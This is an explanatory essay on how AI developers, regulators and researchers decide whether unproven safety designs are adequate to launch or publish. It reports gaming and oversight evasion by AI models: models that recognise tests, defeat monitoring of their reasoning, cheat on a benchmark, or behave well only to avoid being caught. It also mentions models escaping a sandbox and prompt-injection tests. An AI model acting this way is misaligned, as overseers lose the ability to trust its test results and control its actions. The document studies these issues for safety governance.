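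The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". Under these conditions, even a proof that convinced every expert would not be enough without public support.

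The statement does not specify how broad the consensus must be or how to measure public support. Häggström cites polls suggesting that a majority in the West wants to slow the race to superintelligence, so the public support condition did not look close to being met in 2025.

The proposed ban covers development as well as deployment, so scientists could not study a finished superintelligence in confinement, as Bostrom suggests doing. Any consensus would have to rest on theory and on evidence from weaker systems. That would make formal proofs especially valuable, though scientists would still have to agree on whether the proofs' assumptions held.

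### How medicine treats promising but unproven drugs

Medicine has a settled rule for treatments that may work but lack proof. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug first tests it in the laboratory and usually in animals, and then in three phases of trials in people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs, gives these typical figures:

| Phase | Participants | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
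|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Safety and dose | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Effectiveness and side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Effectiveness and rarer side effects | 25–30% |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column shows that only about 6% or 7% of the drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases, even though each looked promising enough for a company to pay for the trials. Many fail because they don't work well enough, not because they are dangerous, so the figure doesn't estimate how often a safety method would cause a disaster. But it shows that a developer's optimism before independent tests can be a poor guide to the results. The company has to provide the evidence, and it generally cannot sell the drug unless the FDA decides that the evidence is sufficient.

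The FDA's expanded access rules make an exception for patients who cannot wait. A patient can receive an unapproved drug if they have a serious or immediately life-threatening condition, have no comparable alternative and cannot join a trial. The possible benefit must justify the risk, and the treatment must not interfere with the trials. The patient must give informed consent, and an ethics board normally reviews the plan.

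Bostrom's comparison of a launch to risky surgery resembles this exception, since ageing is fatal and has no cure. The likeness breaks down in several places:

- A patient who takes an unapproved drug risks their own life. A launch would give the drug to everyone, including those who refuse it and children who might otherwise live for another 80 years.
- A patient with months to live can't wait for a trial to finish. Most people alive today could wait several years for better evidence, though some could not.
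- Expanded access must leave the trials intact. An irreversible launch would end them.
- A phase 1 trial exposes a few dozen people, and doctors can stop it. If a superintelligence hid its failures until it was beyond control, the first serious test could expose everyone.
- Drug trials compare many similar patients, which lets statisticians estimate how often a treatment fails. There may be only one first launch of a superintelligence.

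The first difference is hard to overcome even with excellent evidence, because it concerns permission. But some features of drug regulation can apply to AI even if the two are not closely comparable. A developer of a formal safety method could accept the burden of proof, publish in advance which results would count as failure, and let someone else judge the evidence. Staged trials also make sense wherever a failure at one stage is survivable.

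### What the leading companies require of themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. A framework typically lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets thresholds for them. When a model reaches a threshold, the company has to add safeguards. The company usually runs the tests, interprets the results and makes the decision.

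Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and company leaders decide. OpenAI must halt development of a model at the highest level, "Critical", until it has specified safeguards for that level. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

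In late 2026, OpenAI judged that two new models had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and the lower "High" level for biological and chemical risks. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's findings. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released outside the company after it had reached the High level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI responded to these ratings with closer monitoring and what it called its strongest safeguards yet, but still released both models.

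OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than the previous model and was better at evading some monitoring of its written reasoning. The two new models scored about the same as their predecessor on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

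Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3, from February 2026, replaced that promise with commitments to publish regular reports on the risks from Anthropic's models and to delay development only in narrower circumstances, which depend partly on the company's position relative to competitors. Anthropic's leaders make the decision, with outside review in some cases.

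Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. Under the September 2025 version, a company governance body had to judge the case adequate before general release. Google has since added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover abilities that could help a model evade human oversight.

### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

Companies have argued that a model is safe because it cannot do serious harm, because it has no tendency to, or because monitoring would stop it. Google DeepMind based one early safety case on inability. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* presents tests of two abilities that a model would probably need for scheming: working out facts about its own deployment, and reasoning about how to get around oversight. A model that fails the tests very likely cannot scheme successfully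 once deployed. The researchers made this argument for the Gemini models of the time, but it is unclear whether it affected Google's decision to release Gemini 2.5.

The argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm stops working when models improve enough. Anthropic reached that point in 2025, when it prepared a report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the six-month project, which gathered information from hundreds of people and produced about 60 pages on nine routes to catastrophic harm. Bowman found that existing models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. The team had planned to make three separate arguments, based on ability, alignment and monitoring, but this was inadequate for current models.

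Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published a review by its own staff and another by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Because outsiders could examine the argument, this process is closer to medical practice than a company's private judgment would be. But Anthropic still made the decision, and "very low" cannot be compared with a numerical limit such as Aaronson's 2%.

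Häggström thinks the approach breaks down for more capable systems because it is circular. Test results are informative only if the model is not deceiving its testers, and developers rely on tests to find out whether it would. He also points out that testers have to use a model before they know whether it is safe to use, so a model that was dangerously good at manipulating people would already be talking to the staff testing it for that ability.

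He finds a precedent in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Physicists there thought a nuclear explosion was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Their written report, dated 1946, still called further work "highly desirable", but the first test had taken place in July 1945. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks", and released the model anyway. Both judgments turned out to be right, but in each case people went ahead with an argument that its own writers considered incomplete.

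### How Google applied the standard to Gemini 4

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 with a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers misuse, loss of control and alignment, and includes sections on external testing and on the assumptions behind its loss-of-control assessment. It also reports that AI was automating parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated it from start to finish.

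Google wrote that it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching thresholds for helping with major cyberattacks, helping with biological weapons, and undermining human oversight. The last possibility weakens the kind of argument Google DeepMind had made for earlier models, that a model is safe because it is unable to undermine oversight. Argon's safety case has to rely more on monitoring and on evidence about what the model is inclined to do.

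Those two kinds of evidence also have problems. In his review, *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz notes that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models did. It can also often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, although this makes it worse at hard tasks. He quotes reasoning in which Argon decides not to tamper with a compiler because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. Argon behaved well, but its reason might not apply when it thinks nobody will write a paper about it.

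To keep the monitoring useful, Google avoids training the model directly against its monitors, for the reason Shah and colleagues gave. Mowshowitz thinks such precautions have prevented serious damage so far, but that monitoring is getting harder for other reasons, including that models do more reasoning without writing it down.

His broader complaint is about the standard of evidence, because Google and its competitors increasingly make "holistic" assessments, in which staff run many tests and then form an overall judgment. Mowshowitz considers this reasonable in a company with a strong safety culture but worthless in one that wants to look safe. He thinks the decisions so far have been reasonable, but that no company is willing to commit to anything. He also criticises the report for switching which older model it compares Argon with, so that Argon always comes out ahead. He says a statement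 that results "satisfied required launch thresholds" does not make him feel great.

Google's estimates of harm are also too uncertain to serve as a limit. In its framework report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called them highly uncertain because there is little historical data, and used them to decide which scenarios deserved most attention. Such estimates can show which dangers matter more, but not that the total risk is below a given figure.

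Google was more cautious with its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which is designed for programming and cybersecurity. It announced Carbon about two weeks after Argon's release. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026), Google first gave the model to a selected group of cybersecurity defenders. It planned to extend access to trusted partners and then to the public, collecting feedback and improving its safeguards between stages.

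In one test, attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model read. None of the attacks succeeded against Carbon, compared with 0.7% against Argon. Cheating attempts on a programming benchmark fell to 0.4%, and alerts about serious behaviour that conflicted with instructions fell by almost 80% during work with Google's teams. Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* adds that a 0% success rate does not guarantee protection against every possible attack.

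A formal method could improve on this in a few narrow cases. For example, engineers might prove that a gatekeeper never passes on a certain kind of command, whatever the model has read. But nobody can yet prove the claim Google most needs, that the model won't undermine oversight.

### Who checks the companies

Companies do most of this testing internally, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026. The article describes an Anthropic paper arguing that single-question tests may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops, for example when a user gradually changes the context.

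Events at OpenAI show why it matters who does the checking. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026. In his resignation statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the problem lies in their culture as well as their rules. The same month, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The three dispute this. According to the Associated Press, one of them said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns.

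The European Union's AI Act adds some outside scrutiny. It imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter set criteria in advance for what risk they will accept, including a safety margin for uncertainty, and should not release a model whose risks fail those criteria. They normally have to involve independent evaluators, and they report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break the Act's rules for these models, and it can require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

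A different part of the Act, for high-risk uses such as some medical and hiring systems, requires the provider to judge the residual risk acceptable, but these duties do not apply until December 2027. Van Lier and colleagues point out that the Act does not fully settle how to decide what is acceptable, and that the American government's voluntary AI risk framework deliberately leaves this to organisations, regulators and communities. The code of practice similarly lets developers propose their own criteria, although the AI Office can challenge them.

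California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They must follow their framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The state does not approve models before release. A developer could meet much of the law's requirement by publishing a weak framework and following it.

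American federal law adds little. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* reported that Congress was debating several bills to require safeguards, while President Trump called fears about AI safety a "hoax" and his administration rejected closer scrutiny of the leading companies. The government tests models before release, but according to Mediafax, companies take part voluntarily. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but decided not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #79*), so outsiders cannot check a model against it.

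| Rule | What the developer must show | Who judges | If the developer falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | An argument, in published reports, about the risks from its models | Anthropic, with some outside review | Delay in limited circumstances |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Sufficient safeguards for the threshold a model has reached | OpenAI's leaders, on the advice of an internal group | More safeguards or no release |
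| Google DeepMind's framework | An adequate safety case at a critical level | A governance body within Google | No general release |
| EU code of practice | Risk within criteria set in advance | The developer, then the AI Office | No release under the code; fines or withdrawal under the Act |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework that the developer follows | California's attorney general | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

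None of these rules requires a formal guarantee. A developer could offer a proof as evidence under any of them, but would have to explain what the proof covers and how the proof's assumptions hold for the real system. The rules do not set a higher standard for a system whose safety depends on one unvalidated method than for a system with several familiar safeguards.

SB 53 also has a gap for small research groups. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. A non-profit that found a way to build a superintelligence around a formal goal might have too little revenue to be required to publish a framework before launching. If it needed less computing power than the law's threshold, it would not count as a frontier developer under SB 53.

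## Should an unvalidated safety design be published?

A small research group may have no legal duty to disclose its safety design, but it still has to decide whether to publish it. Publication can let other people find a flaw that the group missed. It can also lead someone to build the design with the flaw still in it, or show people who care little about safety how to build more capable AI.

How much each of these matters depends on the design. QACI's formal goal is hard to misuse on its own, because nobody has an AI that can pursue a formal goal. A method for building such an AI would be much more dangerous to publish, since anyone could then give it a different goal. Training methods such as debate raise another concern. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) note in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that the same technique often makes an AI system both safer and more useful, and that a more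 useful system brings in money for training a more capable one.

### The case for restraint

Tamsin Leake, who devised QACI, argues in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2024) that far more people, with far more resources, are trying to build superintelligence of any kind than to build an aligned one. Most ideas about AI help both groups, so the larger group gains more from them. Leake therefore wants researchers to ask whether an idea helps alignment more than capabilities before they publish it, and thinks the answer is almost never yes. Leake adds that every alignment design is only a few changes away from an unaligned one, and that none fails harmlessly if built badly.

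As an alternative, Leake proposes private discussion among alignment researchers who trust one another. But Leake admitted that nobody had set up a way to do this, and advised researchers to keep their ideas to themselves in the meantime. This would make alignment harder to solve, but Leake considered that better than continuing to help the other side. Leake's own record is more open, since QACI's definitions are public.

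MIRI had adopted a milder policy six years earlier. Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep results internal unless they decided to release them, usually for an expected, specific safety benefit.

One of Soares's reasons was that nobody can easily predict which insights will help capabilities. He gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, to show how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and publishing it could not have sped up AI. Probability theory cannot classify pictures by itself, but researchers relied on it to develop machine learning that can. MIRI could not tell which of the two its own results would resemble.

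Another reason was that researchers were censoring themselves. Some avoided whole areas of thought because an insight there might turn out to be dangerous. At MIRI's closed retreats, researchers reported that they could think more freely because they could decide whether to share an idea after they had it. Soares also thought that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders and took a long time to explain.

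He expected substantial drawbacks, including less feedback and more difficulty recruiting researchers and raising money. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the experiment was useful because others would learn from its consequences. OpenAI had written in its charter that it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons.

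In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether the staff had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since published research has not solved alignment either. But people who had not seen the work could not help him find out what went wrong.

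Most of MIRI's other research also remained private by default in 2020, although staff published some of it. By the time of its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI's top priority was public communication and policy change, though it still supported some technical research. Its governance staff now publish regularly. They had six papers accepted for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference in 2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), and in September the MIRI Technical Governance Team posted a guide to verifying how much computing power AI developers use. Work on inspection and regulation is unlikely to help anyone build a more capable AI, so publishing it does not show that MIRI has abandoned its 2018 reasoning.

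### When a better design tempts someone to launch

Publishing a safety technique can bring forward a dangerous launch even if the technique works. Binder calls this the risk compensation effect. In his example, humanity should wait until the launch risk falls to about 1%, but a government that fears defeat in war would launch at about 9%.

Suppose the launch risk is now 20%, and a research group has a design that it believes would cut the risk to 8%. If the group publishes, the government will launch at once. The table gives humanity's chance of a good outcome in this and several other cases, calculated from Binder's formula.

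| What happens | When the launch takes place | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The design stays private, and the government waits until the risk is 9% | In 8 years | 90% |
| The group publishes, the design works, and the government launches | Now | 92% |
| The group publishes, the design works, and everyone waits until the risk is 1% | In 21 years | 97% |
| The design stays private, and an agreement makes everyone wait until the risk is 1% | In 30 years | 96% |
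| The group publishes, but the real risk is 15%, and the government launches | Now | 85% |

The launch at 8% is much worse for humanity than waiting, but without the design, the government would have launched at 9% eight years later. Publishing a design that works therefore does harm here only if something would have changed in those eight years, such as an international agreement to wait. With these numbers, publishing does harm if the chance of such an agreement is above about 31%.

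The last row is more worrying for an unvalidated design, because nobody knows how much the design reduces the risk. The government launches because it believes the risk is 8%. If the true figure is above about 10%, humanity would have been better off if the group had not published the design, even with no prospect of an agreement.

Guest and colleagues call the intermediate range of safety a "dangerous valley". A developer keeps much of the benefit of a launch but bears only part of the harm, so a system can be safe enough that the developer wants to launch it but still too dangerous for everyone else. They recommend licences that let a regulator block a launch, and limits on how many organisations can launch. If such rules existed, an author would have less reason to worry about publishing, because the people most tempted to use the design could not launch a system without permission.

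The effect can be much stronger if safety also lets a developer build something more powerful. Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, begins with the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. In Trammell's model, a laboratory chooses how capable an AI to deploy after other people have done the safety work. It tries to maximise

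e^(−C/S) × (k + C)

Here C is the AI's capability, S is the amount of safety work, and k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The first factor is the chance of survival, and the second is what the laboratory gains if people survive. As capability increases, the second factor rises at a proportional rate of 1/(k + C) and the first falls at a proportional rate of 1/S. The laboratory stops adding capability when these rates are equal, which gives C = S − k. If S is no greater than k, it deploys nothing. The next table uses k = 1.

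| Safety work | Capability chosen | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if capability cannot exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 90% |

More safety work always makes a catastrophe more likely if capability has no limit, because the laboratory uses the extra safety to build something more powerful, but if capability is limited, further safety work eventually makes one less likely. Trammell thinks aviation followed this second pattern. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly in them and there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, more safety work made each flight safer, because passengers would have gained very little from flying recklessly.

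Trammell does not know how large the effect is for AI. Developers of superintelligence are probably far from the point where more capability stops benefiting them, so the early rows of the table may describe them better than the later ones. But the model assumes that the laboratory does no safety work of its own and that no government limits what it deploys.

### Problems that decision-makers cannot see

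Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that solving the safety problems that company leaders and officials understand brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the ones that are obscure to them. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a system while a problem they understand remains open, but they may well deploy one with problems they do not notice.

Suppose researchers have a 10% chance each year of solving a hidden problem that would otherwise be fatal, and leaders will deploy as soon as they see no open problems. If the visible problems take eight years to solve, researchers have about a 57% chance of solving the hidden one in time. If a new method solves the visible problems in three years, that chance falls to about 27%.

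One of the neglected problems in Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* is that AI systems may need to be good at philosophy before people can safely use them for safety research. A company could pass every safety test it knows of without considering this. Dai concludes that the most important work is to make hidden problems visible to decision-makers. Making them visible would be almost as good as solving them, because leaders would then wait.

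Microsoft could apparently have used existing training methods to make an early version of its Bing chatbot less obviously misaligned. Guest and colleagues suggest it may have been better for the world that Microsoft failed to, because the chatbot's behaviour alerted many people to alignment problems without causing much harm.

Dai's argument applies particularly to formal methods. A company's board can mistake a theorem for a finished solution, because its members will find it hard to notice a mistake in the specification or the assumptions. An impressive proof may therefore remove the leaders' last visible reason to wait while the more serious doubts remain.

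Several readers objected that leaders do not stop for problems they can see. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders will deploy anyway, solving a visible problem makes the system safer without bringing the deployment date forward.

Another reader distrusted any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others will respond badly. The reply was that developers of more capable AI could defend their work in the same way, by trusting others to make it safe. Dai also considers Paul Christiano's counterargument that researchers may have to solve visible problems first to gain the skills they need for hidden ones. Dai answers that there may be even less visible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

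### What outside readers can find

The strongest reason to publish is that outsiders notice mistakes that authors miss. Suppose each competent reader has a 5% chance of spotting a particular flaw, independently of the others. Three colleagues would have about a 14% chance of finding it between them, and fifty outside readers about 92%. The two researchers who found the flaw in OCB2 could do so because its proofs were public, though the scheme had been in print for 14 years by then.

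A group can now do part of this checking without publishing, by having an AI system formalise its proof and run it through Lean. But a Lean check could not have uncovered one reader's objection that QACI might pick out the values of someone like Mao Zedong.

Publishing a design also does not ensure that anyone checks it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim. Navaie judged the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. An author who publishes in the hope of scrutiny should probably also ask particular critics to look for flaws, because people can build a published design even if nobody has examined it.

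Alignment researchers who disagreed with Leake doubted that publication does much harm. They argued that ideas that greatly improve AI are hard to find, and that AI companies ignore most suggestions because they already have more than they can test. An unvalidated design has little evidence behind it, so it is the kind of suggestion companies would ignore. The critics also thought that fear of saying something dangerous makes researchers worse at thinking about alignment, and some added that people cannot do their best work in secrecy.

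The fear may be strongest among newcomers. The forum post *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* originally urged great caution about publishing. Its author later added a note withdrawing strong support for it, saying they had been too new to the field to judge which research was dangerous. They also thought their determination never to advance capabilities, even slightly, had held back their own progress. Neel Nanda had criticised the post, writing that newcomers "wildly overthink the harms of publishing", which makes them anxious and more likely to leave the field.

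The same post quotes a rough estimate by Christiano, who guessed that:

- researchers working on existential safety make up 1% to 10% of AI researchers;
- their work speeds up capabilities about 10% as much as it would if they worked on capabilities directly;
- speeding up capabilities by a month does ten times as much harm as speeding up safety research by a month does good.

Multiplying the three figures gives an estimated harm of between 1% and 10% of the benefit, averaged over a whole field. But a few publications could do most of the harm, and one commenter worried mainly about experienced researchers who had made real progress on how to build AGI.

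An author with a promising design for aligning superintelligence therefore cannot rely entirely on the reassurance that Nanda offers beginners. The forum post also notes that authors are tempted to be inconsistent, thinking an idea could matter a great deal for alignment while they develop it, then telling themselves it probably isn't very good when they decide whether to publish. An author who considers a design important enough to work on for years should take its possible misuse equally seriously.

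### Between publication and secrecy

Resolution, the non-profit that pursues several formal methods at once, intends to publish openly and quickly by default, after reviewing whether a safety finding could also help someone do harm (a dual-use review). The founders favour openness because it makes working with other organisations easier.

Another option is to share a design only with people who work on safety. MIRI's 2018 policy allowed for this, including sharing with other closed research groups. Guest and colleagues suggest that researchers consider giving dual-use findings only to people who are building safeguards for powerful AI. They accept that this will often be the wrong choice, because it conflicts with scientific openness and makes findings harder to check and build on. In 2023 they wrote that the UK's AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had expressed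 some intention to help with such exchanges.

Limited sharing loses less scrutiny if the reviewers are good. If ten experts each have a 20% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is about 89%, almost as high as for the fifty ordinary readers. That figure again assumes they judge independently, and a small group of researchers who trust one another may share the same blind spots. MIRI acknowledged that delay has drawbacks too, since the longer it held back a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely someone else was to duplicate the work.

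Navaie proposes a more formal system, a code for research that makes safety claims. It would require stronger evidence for claims whose failure would have more severe and less reversible consequences. It has four levels of disclosure, to balance openness against the need to protect dangerous information and commercial secrets, and a procedure for settling cases in which publication might be harmful. Navaie intends the code to make claims easier for others to inspect and challenge, not to certify that any system is safe.

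| Norm | Status | What it asks of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2018 policy | Written, for its own staff | Keep most results private unless there is a reason to release them |
| OpenAI's charter | Written, as an expectation | Publish less in future because of safety and security concerns |
| Resolution's default | Written, for its own staff | Publish openly and quickly after a dual-use review |
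| Leake's plea | Proposed | Share AI ideas only in private with trusted alignment researchers |
| Guest and colleagues' advice | Proposed | Consider sharing dual-use findings only with people who build safeguards |
| Navaie's code | Proposed | Choose among four levels of disclosure and have others verify safety claims |

The written norms apply only to the organisations that wrote them, so none covers whether an independent researcher should publish a design for aligning superintelligence.

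### What the author should state

An author who does publish can reduce the danger of a premature launch by saying plainly what the design lacks. For QACI, such a statement might read:

1. The design assumes that the AI cannot forge the signature on the person's answer, and that the person would answer wisely.
2. Nobody has proved that a high-scoring action leads to a good outcome.
3. Nobody has tested the assumptions, and tests on today's systems would reveal little about whether the signature could withstand a superintelligence.
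4. Nobody should run an AI on this goal. The author would reconsider only after independent reviewers had confirmed a proof of the second point and found strong evidence for the assumptions.

The third item follows Guest and colleagues' recommendation that researchers make clear when a technique that works on existing systems may fail on more capable ones. A general admission of limitations is much weaker. Nine of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot discussed their limitations, but in a separate audit of eight papers, hardly any gave an organised list of uncertainties or estimated the remaining risk. The debate safety case is a better model because it marks missing evidence with blank boxes.

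A statement like this also answers part of Dai's concern, because it describes the hidden problems in words a company's board or a regulator can understand. A board would learn from the second item that the theorem it most needs does not exist. Leake objects that labelling an idea as dangerous still draws attention to it. A warning would not stop a reckless developer, but it could stop one who had mistaken a promising design for a finished one.

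If a reckless developer could run the design, the author can publish the specification, proof and assumptions, but share the details needed to build the system only with chosen reviewers. Outsiders could then look for flaws in the published parts, but the reviewers would have to check whether the built system matches the proof.
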